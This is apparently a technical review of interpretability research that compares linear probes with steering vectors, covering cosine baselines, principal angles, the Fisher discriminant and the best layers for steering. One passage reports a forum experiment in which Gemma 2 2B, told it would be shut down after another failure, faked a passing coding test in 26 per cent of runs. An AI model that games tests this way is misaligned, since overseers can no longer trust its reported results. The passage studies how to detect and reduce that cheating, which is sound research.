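Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can show how well the wording alone predicts the label. Tsatsos paired prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with requests to harm a person. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, and the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. However, on another set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. In image models, *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained new probes on false positives, which are images that a concept's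 original probe had wrongly accepted. The new probes were very similar to the original, even though they were trained without any examples of the concept.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

A single direction may not capture all the differences between the values of a concept such as the month of the year. If two concepts each span a plane, the cosine between one direction from each may be a poor measure of how the planes are related. For example, if both concepts span the plane of the first two coordinates, and an experiment estimates (1, 0, 0) for one and (0, 1, 0) for the other, the cosine is zero even though the planes are identical.

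Principal angles compare whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If U and V are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

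In the example above, both cosines are 1. If the second concept instead used the plane of the first and third coordinates, the cosines would be 1 and 0, because the planes share exactly one direction. The cosine between a single direction from each plane could be anything from −1 to 1, depending on which differences the examples emphasised.

Researchers can estimate a subspace from several datasets, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for each behaviour. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space typically have a largest principal cosine of about 0.09, compared with 0.016 for two random directions. Noisy extra dimensions can also raise the apparent overlap, so subspace estimates need the same checks as single directions.

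### What should a cosine be compared with?

Many papers compare the cosine between two directions with the cosines between random vectors. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, notes that any cosine above 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero in the models it studied. Because activations are concentrated along some directions, a cosine above this threshold is weak evidence that the two concepts are linked.

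Shuffled labels give a better baseline. The experimenter randomly reassigns the labels, recomputes both directions in the same way, and repeats this several hundred times. The shuffled directions keep the same activations, token position, dominant dimensions and comparison group. With three equally large groups for anger, happiness and neutral text, the shuffled means differ only by chance but still form a roughly equilateral triangle. The shuffled cosines therefore centre on 0.5, because both directions subtract the same neutral mean. If each example has two labels, shuffling them as a pair also preserves their correlation.

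Pandey used this baseline for sycophancy and lying. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also used it, for different kinds of error on medical questions. On average, 88 per cent of the vector for each kind of error lay along a common direction for "incorrect versus correct". When the researchers shuffled the error labels among the wrong answers, the figure was 63 per cent. The real overlap was significantly higher, but much of it would have appeared for arbitrary groups of wrong answers.

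A shuffling test can miss a real alignment when the shuffled cosines vary too widely. *SteerCheck* (2026) randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference vector and found that the resulting directions could stay aligned with the real one. When the numbers of reversed and unreversed pairs differ by chance, some of the true direction remains in the average. Using more pairs doesn't help, because this remainder and the noise shrink at the same rate. Subtracting each group's own mean before shuffling should reduce the problem.

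The choice of baseline can change the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the directions for six of seven models failed to beat random vectors, but only three failed to beat shuffled labels. So random vectors are not always the easier baseline to beat, especially when an experiment takes the best of many scores.

Directions for real but irrelevant labels are another useful comparison. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions, from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. After the base models were turned into reasoning models by training on another model's written reasoning (distillation), the safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. Most of the control directions rotated about as much, so the rotation was not specific to safety. It also did little harm to the probes, whose AUROC on the new models changed by at most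 0.011 on the original test set.

For a whole profile, each shuffle should use the same reassigned labels at every layer, because neighbouring layers are not independent. The experimenter can then compare the real rise or fall with those in the shuffled profiles. If a paper highlights the layer with the lowest cosine, the fair comparison is with the lowest cosine in each shuffled profile, at whichever layer it occurs.

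## At a single layer, do the best probe and the best steering vector point the same way?

The best probe and the best steering vector at a layer usually point in different directions. A good probe gives little weight to dimensions where activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. But later layers may respond to those same dimensions, and a good steering vector works by changing what later layers compute. The two directions can therefore differ even if they come from the same examples, layer and token.

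### The best linear probe

Let Δμ be the difference in means, and let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how activations vary around the average of their own class. A probe w places the two class averages w·Δμ apart, and its scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The best linear probe makes the gap as large as possible compared with that spread:

separation = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

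If activations varied equally in every direction, the best w would be Δμ itself. When they don't, we can rescale the space until they do, take the difference in means there, and convert it back into a probe for the original activations. The result is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

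Suppose the means differ by (1, 1), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Dividing each coordinate of this difference by its standard deviation gives (0.5, 2), and dividing again gives a probe for the original activations, (0.25, 4).

| Direction | Gap between class averages | Spread within a class | Separation | AUROC |
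|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Discriminant, (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so they are about 41 degrees apart. The discriminant separates the classes more than twice as well as the other direction because it gives almost no weight to the noisy first coordinate.

Whether it also steers better depends on the later layers. Suppose the behaviour depends on a weighted sum g·h, so that adding v changes it by g·v. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the effects are:

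| What later layers use | Effect of the difference in means | Effect of the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates, g = (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Only the noisy one, g = (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only the quiet one, g = (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For a small push of fixed length, the best steering vector points along g, which the labelled examples don't determine. The difference in means is still a reasonable guess, because adding it to the average activation without the concept gives the average activation with the concept, in every coordinate. Adding the discriminant would move the second coordinate but barely change the first.

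### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when interpreting the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. Even an accurate classifier's weights can point to the wrong place, because they form a filter that extracts the signal. The surgeon needs the pattern, which shows how the signal appears in the recordings.

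*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, gives a simple example. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Adding them recovers the quantity perfectly, so the classifier gives both a weight of 1, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity.

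Haufe's method converts a filter w into a pattern by multiplying it by Σ_h, the covariance of the activations over both classes together. Each entry of the result is, up to a constant, the covariance between one activation coordinate and the probe's score. In the brain example, the pure-noise measurement then gets a value near zero.

With two equally common classes in the two-dimensional example, this covariance matrix is [[4.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]]. Multiplying it by the discriminant (0.25, 4) gives (2.06, 2.06), which is parallel to the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker show that this always holds for the discriminant, since

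Σ_h Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

where π is the share of examples that have the concept. So the discriminant is the filter and the difference in means is its pattern. However, a pattern only shows which activations accompany the concept in the examples, whether or not they affect the behaviour.

### The causal inner product

The two directions can differ even without noise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives another reason from the need to change one concept without changing others. Its analysis is set at the end of the network, where a word's logit is the dot product of the final activation h and the word's unembedding vector.

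If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are h·(queen − king), where h is the final hidden state and each word stands for its unembedding vector. If "woman" minus "man" and other such pairs point the same way, along a direction g, then g is a probe for the male–female concept that works for all these pairs. It also doesn't pick up concepts that merely correlate with gender, whereas a trained probe might learn to detect French if French text were mostly about men.

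A steering vector s for gender has to raise the score along the probe direction g without changing the scores for concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word starts with a capital. So s·g must be positive, and s·k must be zero for the direction k of each such concept. Suppose g = (1, 0) and k = (1, 1) for capitalisation. Adding g would raise both scores by 1, so the model would also become more likely to capitalise the word. Adding (1, −1) would raise the gender score by 1 and leave the capitalisation score unchanged. The cosine between this steering vector and g is only 0.71.

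Park and colleagues connect the probe and the steering vector with a causal inner product, which replaces u·v with uᵀMv. They choose the matrix M so that the directions of independently variable concepts become perpendicular. In the example, M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] makes g and k perpendicular, since gᵀMk = 0. M also turns the probe into the steering vector, since Mg = (1, −1). They prove that such an M does this in general if there are enough independently variable concepts to span the space.

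To estimate M, they assume that the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads them to use the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, which they set to 1 without a principled reason. The inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors turns a probe into a steering vector, whereas the Fisher discriminant uses the inverse covariance of the activations to turn the difference in means into a probe.

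In Llama 2-7B, Park and colleagues found a shared direction for 26 of 27 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part. After "Long live the", the model's top word was "king". Adding the male–female steering vector changed the top word to "queen", and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" did not change.

A forum critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. If so, near-zero products between independent concepts are weak evidence that this inner product captures meaning. The steering experiments don't depend on that evidence, but they test only the final activation and single-word choices. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where most steering happens, to future work.

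Their argument also casts doubt on using the cosine to compare a probe with a steering vector. If we double the first coordinate of every final activation and halve it in every unembedding vector, the model's predictions stay the same. But a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, although their dot product is still 2. The dot product, which gives the change in the probe's score when we add the steering vector, doesn't depend on this choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more broadly that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

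### Between the probe and the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker provide the most direct test at intermediate layers. They compared a whole series of directions that runs from the discriminant to the difference in means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

The direction is close to the discriminant when λ is small, because the covariance matters most, and approaches the difference in means, Δμ, as λ grows and the added term outweighs the covariance. Here λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 2.125, and the direction at λ = τ has a cosine of 0.91 with Δμ and a separation of 1.50.

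With real activations, λ was also needed because there were fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated Σ had no inverse. At very small λ, the direction keeps only the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation in the training examples, so it works poorly as a probe on new examples.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer about 44 per cent of the way up. For truthfulness, the probe had to distinguish true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The measure of steering was how much it changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the best false one. For sentiment, the data were 2,000 Yelp reviews, and the measure of steering was how much it changed the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

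They compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For one sentence it is

KL = Σ p₀(v) log(p₀(v) / p₁(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities before and after steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at a small fixed divergence.

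In the main experiment, the probe and the steering intervention used somewhat different texts. The sentiment probe, for example, used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only its first 24. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives the range over the three models:

| | Truthfulness, main | Truthfulness, matched | Sentiment, main | Sentiment, matched |
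|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ for probing | 0.3τ–3τ | 0.3τ–3τ | τ–3τ | 3τ–32τ |
| Best λ for steering | 32τ–316τ | 3τ–316τ | 10τ–32τ | 10τ to Δμ itself |
| Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ | 21–64% | 19–130% | 76–100% | 22–54% |
| Gain of the best in-between direction over Δμ | 1–10% | 4–87% | 27–56% | −1 to 31% |

In every model, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were, for both concepts and with both sets of texts. In the main experiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means had 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the difference in means barely separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60), but steering along it still moved the model toward true answers.

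### Does the result hold at other layers?

The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way up, using six directions instead of fourteen. With three models and two concepts, this gave 60 combinations. For each one, they found the set of directions whose probing accuracy was within one standard error of the best, and did the same for steering. They counted probing and steering as separate if the steering set lay further towards the difference in means than the probing set, even if the two sets overlapped.

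This held in 59 of the 60 combinations, and in 55 of them the sets did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference in means did not steer the model. The count overstates the evidence, because neighbouring layers of the same model are far from independent. Still, the result clearly does not depend on the choice of one particular layer.

From three eighths of the way through the layers onwards, the AUROC of the best probe for any given concept and model varied by at most 0.04 between layers. For truthfulness in Llama, it peaked at 0.960 at layer 14 and was 0.937 at layer 28. But at layers 8 to 20 of Llama and 8 to 18 of Qwen, steering along the best probe's direction changed truthfulness only 16 to 70 per cent as much as steering along the difference in means.

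### Where exactly is the best steering direction?

The finding that the best probe and the best steering vector differ is more stable than the exact location of the steering vector. For sentiment, directions partway along the series steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference in means in the main experiment. When the text used to estimate the direction matched the text being steered, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen. So most of the gain came from the mismatch between the two texts.

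In Gemma, the apparent 87 per cent gain for truthfulness on the matched texts comes mostly from a weaker difference in means, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Results also varied with depth in Llama, where an in-between direction clearly beat the difference in means for truthfulness at layers 16 and 18 but not at layer 14.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it. In the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect, the best probe and the best steering direction again differed. An in-between direction steered truthfulness 73 per cent better than the difference in means in Llama, and 40 per cent better in Qwen. However, their method rotates some activations more than others. Near these in-between directions, it acted more strongly on the test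 questions than on the neutral sentences used to set the limit, which gave those directions an unfair advantage.

Most of the results can be explained approximately by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference in means, Δμ, changes the behaviour. A direction's effect relative to that of Δμ is then its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by how much harder one can push along it for the same side effect. Directions near the probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so they should steer weakly.

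Over the series of directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The approximation fails for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where in-between directions did better than predicted. Part of the component perpendicular to Δμ must also have affected sentiment, so later layers sometimes use more than the difference in means.

A weakness of the limit on side effects is that directions that disturb neutral sentences equally may not disturb the task equally. As a partial check, the researchers varied the limit from a quarter to four times its original value. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in every case.

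They also tried a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, they steered towards "unknown" and counted how often the model declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer it was unsure of. In Llama, the difference in means raised the rate by 44 percentage points and the probe raised it by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18. For some concepts, then, a good probe steers nearly as well as the difference in means.

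### Moving the two directions to another model

An experimenter who moves a probe and a steering vector to another model also has to convert them differently. Suppose that a matrix M, plus a constant, converts activations in model A to activations in model B, and that N does the reverse. A steering vector v is a change in the activation, so it becomes Mv. A probe w has to give the same score as before, so it becomes Nᵀw. The two results could point in different directions in model B even if v and w were the same vector in model A.

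Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of model B's own probe, while transferred differences in means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. The probe did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC can't go above 1, so losses among very accurate probes look small. On a scale without that ceiling, probes did better in only 9 of the 12. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

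### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (2025) covers many more concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 500 sampled for each task. A language model wrote responses with and without each concept, and the paper then tests how well different methods detect a concept and steer towards it. Sadeghi and Becker summarise one result as showing that a trained probe and the difference in means can detect a concept equally well but intervene differently. An experimenter therefore can't use detection accuracy to choose which of the two to steer with.

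In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the difference in means was a much worse detector than the best probe. Their disagreement with AxBench may come partly from how the two studies score texts. AxBench takes the highest score over all tokens, while Sadeghi and Becker use the last token's score. When they applied AxBench's rule to their last-token directions, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

SAE features with high input scores often have low output scores. AxBench found that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that SAEs can do better than those baselines.

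*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a forum experiment, tried to use a probe to prevent cheating. It told Gemma 2 2B that it had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model could fake a pass by setting a variable, and did so in 26 per cent of runs. A probe on the activations during the response separated cheating from honest responses well under a given set of conditions. The experiment then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations at every token while the model wrote new responses.

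The cheating rate moved by less than 10 percentage points in five of six tests, whichever of two language models graded the responses, but steering with "calm" and "confident" vectors moved it between 4 and 44 per cent. Steering against a direction from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions lowered cheating by 5 to 45 points in most scenarios.

This is weak evidence. It comes from one small model, with 30 to 50 responses in each suppression test, too few to rule out an effect of 20 points in a single scenario. LessWrong's automated filter also rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. The probe and the steering vectors differed in their training examples as well as their directions, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the result. The probe may have detected the cheating as the model wrote it, after whatever caused it had already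 happened.

### Does training shape reading and writing differently?

The model's weights may be part of the explanation. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) compared the directions in which training changes two kinds of matrices: those that read from the residual stream and those that write to it.

For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to its output. When a matrix reads from the residual stream, a is the activation, so the changes to its weights tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most. For a matrix that writes to the stream, δ determines the directions of the changes instead.

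Ruscio and Thompson measured this in 14 comparisons between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions or match human preferences. They computed the share of each weight change that lay along the 50 directions in which the activations varied most. For the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to others, this share was on average 2.08 times what random changes would give. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, they instead used the 50 directions with the most influence on the unembedding, and the share was only 1.10 times what random changes would give.

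The same difference appeared late in the original training of Pythia-410M and under three different training objectives, so it isn't specific to training for helpfulness or safety. But it is small in absolute terms, because in a model with 4096 dimensions, twice the random share is only 2.4 per cent of the change.

These results could help explain why the discriminant steers poorly. It gives little weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which the query and key matrices learn to use more than chance would predict. Nobody has tested this link. Ruscio and Thompson measured changes to weights, but a matrix can respond strongly to a direction even if late training barely changed its weights along that direction.

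## Is the layer where a concept reads best also the layer where steering works best?

Experimenters often choose a steering layer by training a probe at every layer and picking the one where it is most accurate, but steering at that layer can fail. In one 28-layer model, steering towards joy at the best probing layer had no measurable effect, while steering nine layers earlier made the text more joyful. However, the best probing layer is often poorly defined, because probe accuracy can be nearly constant over much of the network, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The best steering layer also varies with the behaviour and with the rule for setting steering strength at each layer.

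### Emotion in three omni-modal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layer for reading a concept and the best layer for steering it in three omni-modal models, which accept text, sound and images. They used 375 texts, recordings and pictures, divided equally among anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness.

At each layer, they whitened the activations and trained a linear probe to recognise the emotion. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their main model, they scored each layer by the accuracy of probes trained on sound or images and tested on text, which measures how well the emotion directions carry over between kinds of input. A probe trained on text might be most accurate at a different layer.

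For steering, they took the difference in means between emotional and neutral examples at each layer and projected out the top two principal components. They scaled the result to 12 per cent of the activation's length and added it to the activation while the model responded to neutral prompts. A separate emotion classifier then rated the text. The steering effect is the average rise in the probability the classifier gave the target emotion.

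| Model | Layers | Best probing layer (normalised depth) | Best steering layer (normalised depth) | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The researchers had decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if their peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between their curves was below 0.30. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was not below 0.30. Layers where the concept was easier to read therefore tended to be somewhat better for steering too.

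In Qwen, the probe had reached 95 per cent of its highest accuracy by layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering. Steering at the first layer where the probe reached that level would have worked well. Probe accuracy peaked seven layers after the best steering layer because it kept rising slowly until the end of the network.

Wang and colleagues call the steering band, from 0.48 to 0.74 of depth, an architectural invariant, because the best probing layers are much more spread out. Three models are too few to establish an invariant, since three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The peak in MiniCPM is also doubtful, because steering that model towards joy at four layers at once raised the joy score by only 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. If steering hardly works in a model, the position of its best steering layer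 may be mostly noise.

### How large is the gap?

The paper's headline is that steering in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer. The figure comes from a test with 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Rise in joy score | 95% interval | Rise with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
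| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold ratio compares steering at four layers with steering at one, and each of the four received a push of the same relative strength as the single layer. Comparing layer 18 alone with layer 27 gives a ratio of about seven, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Neither ratio is reliable, because both divide by an effect at layer 27 that could be zero.

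A larger experiment gives better evidence that the layer matters. Wang and colleagues steered at each layer separately, with 20 prompts and five random seeds per setting. The effect was close to zero in the first six and last three layers and peaked at layer 18 for joy (0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). Most of the evidence concerns joy. In GPT-5.5's ratings of responses to 150 prompts, steering at the four layers raised joy by 0.25 but sadness and anger by only about 0.02 each.

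Wang and colleagues argue that position, not the number of layers, accounts for most of the 26-fold gap. This is true in ratios, since moving the push from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by 7.2 and using four layers multiplies it by another 3.6. In absolute terms, however, adding layers accounts for 0.40 of the 0.53 difference between the first and last rows, while moving the push accounts for only 0.13.

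Measuring the effect as a probability also exaggerates the benefit of repeated pushes. Suppose the log-odds of a joyful rating start at −4 and each push adds 2. The probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 after one push and to 0.50 after two. The second push adds almost four times as much probability as the first, although both add the same amount to the log-odds. This could explain why, in 8 of the 12 pairs of layers the researchers tested for joy, steering at both layers raised the score by more than the sum of the separate effects.

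Layer 27 is also the last layer, so a vector added there can influence almost no further computation. In another 28-layer Qwen model, Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector worked mainly by making one opening word more likely. But a lack of later layers can't explain the result in Phi-4, where six layers follow the best probing layer.

### The timing account

Wang and colleagues explain the gap in Qwen by the order of three events. Steering works best at about layer 19, the probe reaches 95 per cent of its peak at layer 20, and the word for the target emotion typically first enters the top 50 tokens of the logit lens at layer 23. The researchers call this last event vocabulary commitment. The word's median rank is in the tens of thousands in earlier layers and jumps to the top two at layer 23.

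On this account, the model has represented the emotion by layer 19 but hasn't yet used it to choose a word, so steering there can still influence the choice through later layers. By layer 27, the model has already chosen. This fits the view that middle layers build features and late layers convert them into predictions.

The evidence for the exact order is weak. The steering peak comes only one layer before probe saturation, and its measured position moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when the researchers raised the steering strength from 8 to 12 per cent. They had predicted that the steering peak would lie within four layers of commitment, and the distance was exactly four. They ran this analysis only on Qwen, and their measure of commitment relies on the logit lens, which can miss information that the model stores in another form.

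### The two-factor formula

To turn this account into a prediction, Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs a layer where the concept is already readable and where enough layers remain to act on the push. With p(l) for probe accuracy at layer l and L for the number of the last layer, the formula is

steering effect at l ∝ max(0, p(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

The accuracy must exceed a threshold θ, and more than τ layers must remain. The researchers chose θ and τ separately for each model:

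| Model | θ | τ | Predicted steering peak | Measured steering peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The matches for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak evidence, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and has to reproduce only one, the peak layer. Suppose probe accuracy rises linearly from 0.20 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 27. With τ = 0, the formula peaks halfway between layer 27 and the layer where accuracy crosses the threshold θ. A threshold of 0.30 therefore puts the peak at layer 16, and a threshold of 0.46 puts it at layer 20. Almost any peak in the second half of the network would fit some threshold.

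The fitted values also look odd. In Phi-4, a τ of 14 makes the predicted effect zero from layer 17 onwards, so the predicted peak at layer 16 is the last layer with any predicted effect. A stronger test would be to fit θ and τ on one model and use them to predict the whole steering curve of another.

The formula misses MiniCPM's steering peak by nine layers. The probe is most accurate at layer 10, with 25 layers remaining, so both factors favour steering early. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor, specific to the architecture, sets a minimum depth below which steering has no effect. Nobody has measured such a factor independently, and adding it would make the formula even easier to fit to the data.

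### A case where the two agree

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, found that the layers where probing works well are roughly the same as those where steering works well. They studied jealousy in eight text models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed a difference in means for each of two causes of jealousy: another person doing better than the narrator, and the activity being important to the narrator. As a control, they did the same for the day of the week.

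The accuracy of these directions on pairs of stories left out of the calculation fluctuated in the early layers and settled near 100 per cent in the middle-to-late layers. Shou and Guan then steered the models as the models rated the narrator's jealousy from 1 to 5. Steering with the two causes had erratic effects in early layers, and the effects were strongest and most stable in roughly the same middle-to-late range. In Gemma 3 12B, steering worked reliably from layer 23 onwards. The weekday vector had little effect.

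When a probe is close to perfect over half of the network, it has no meaningful best layer, so the distance between the probing and steering peaks means little. It is more informative to compare the range of layers where probing works with the range where steering works, and here the two overlap. Probes from some early layers were also accurate, but they did badly when Shou and Guan applied them to later layers. Shou and Guan take this as a sign that the early probes had picked up superficial features such as sentence length, but the probes would also transfer badly if the concept's direction rotated between layers.

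### The linear accessibility profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a measure of reading that needs no trained probe. It applies the logit lens at each layer and counts how often the correct answer comes out on top:

A(l) = number of prompts whose top logit-lens token at layer l is the correct answer / number of prompts

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", layer l counts as a hit when its top token is "France". Billa calls A(l) linear accessibility. The full profile also includes the extra accuracy that a small nonlinear network gains by correcting the activation before the unembedding, and the amount by which a small random push changes the logits.

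The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has layers 0 to 25, and five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. A(l) was zero up to layer 15 for all five and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The nonlinear network could find some answers much earlier. At layer 5, it gave the correct next item in a sequence 91 per cent of the time.

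Billa then built a steering vector at every layer. For a chosen answer, such as "November", the vector is the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on prompts with other answers. Adding the vector to those other prompts should make "November" more probable. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between A(l) and this increase was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the kind of prompt.

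A(l) also predicted which concepts respond to steering. Billa built matched sets of prompts for 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, and compared each pair's highest A(l) at any layer with its largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

### Why trained probes chose badly

Billa also trained a logistic regression probe at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer for all five kinds of prompt, yet steering in the early layers did nothing. The table shows how much the target answer's probability rose under different rules for choosing the steering layer. Billa left out trained-probe results for groups with fewer than ten target prompts.

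| Prompts | Best of all layers | Highest A(l), excluding layer 25 | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Steering at the layer picked using the trained probe was useless for sequences but gave 87 per cent of the best effect for arithmetic. The layer picked using A(l) worked well in every case, but this required excluding the last layer, because for geography A(l) is highest at layer 25, where steering has almost no effect. Always steering at layer 24 worked nearly as well as using A(l) in four of the five cases, so A(l) was useful in this model mostly because it pointed to late layers.

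Billa attributes the probe's high accuracy to the activations' 2,304 dimensions, which make any two groups easy to separate. A simpler explanation may be that the groups were unequal in size. Each steering vector came from comparing between 3 and 74 prompts that had the target answer with several hundred others. If the probe had to separate the same groups, it could have been right 88 to 99 per cent of the time by always choosing the larger one. Its 93 per cent accuracy would then be weak evidence that the concept can be read from early layers. AUROC would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on group sizes.

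The small groups also make some of the steering vectors unreliable. The vector for analogies, for example, came from only three prompts with the target answer. The effects also vary between Billa's comparisons. Steering sequences at layer 24 raised the target's probability by 0.350 in one comparison and by 0.157 in another.

### Depth, the floor effect and single tokens

A(l) and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the network, and any two quantities that grow with depth would correlate. Billa therefore removed the linear effect of layer number from both. The remaining correlation was 0.51 over all 130 combinations of layer and prompt type. It remained statistically significant for four of the five prompt types, but not for geography, where it was 0.37.

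This control is incomplete because both curves stay near zero for most of the network and then jump, and a straight line can't remove their shared jump. The 130 points are also far from independent, so the reported p-value of less than one in a billion overstates the evidence.

A floor effect raises the correlation across concepts. Concepts whose answer never appears in the logit lens, and towards which steering never works, cluster in the bottom corner of the plot. In Gemma-2-2B, only 12 of the 24 pairs had an A(l) above 0.1 at any layer, and excluding the rest lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.52. With the same exclusion, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B.

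Low-scoring concepts may also have been steered less strongly, because Billa added the raw difference in means without adjusting its length. The vector for Europe and Asia had a length of 112.5, while the one for natural and artificial had a length of 2.4. Steering with the second had no effect, but it moved the activation only about a fiftieth as far as the first. Repeating the steering with vectors of equal length would show how much of the failure was due to the direction.

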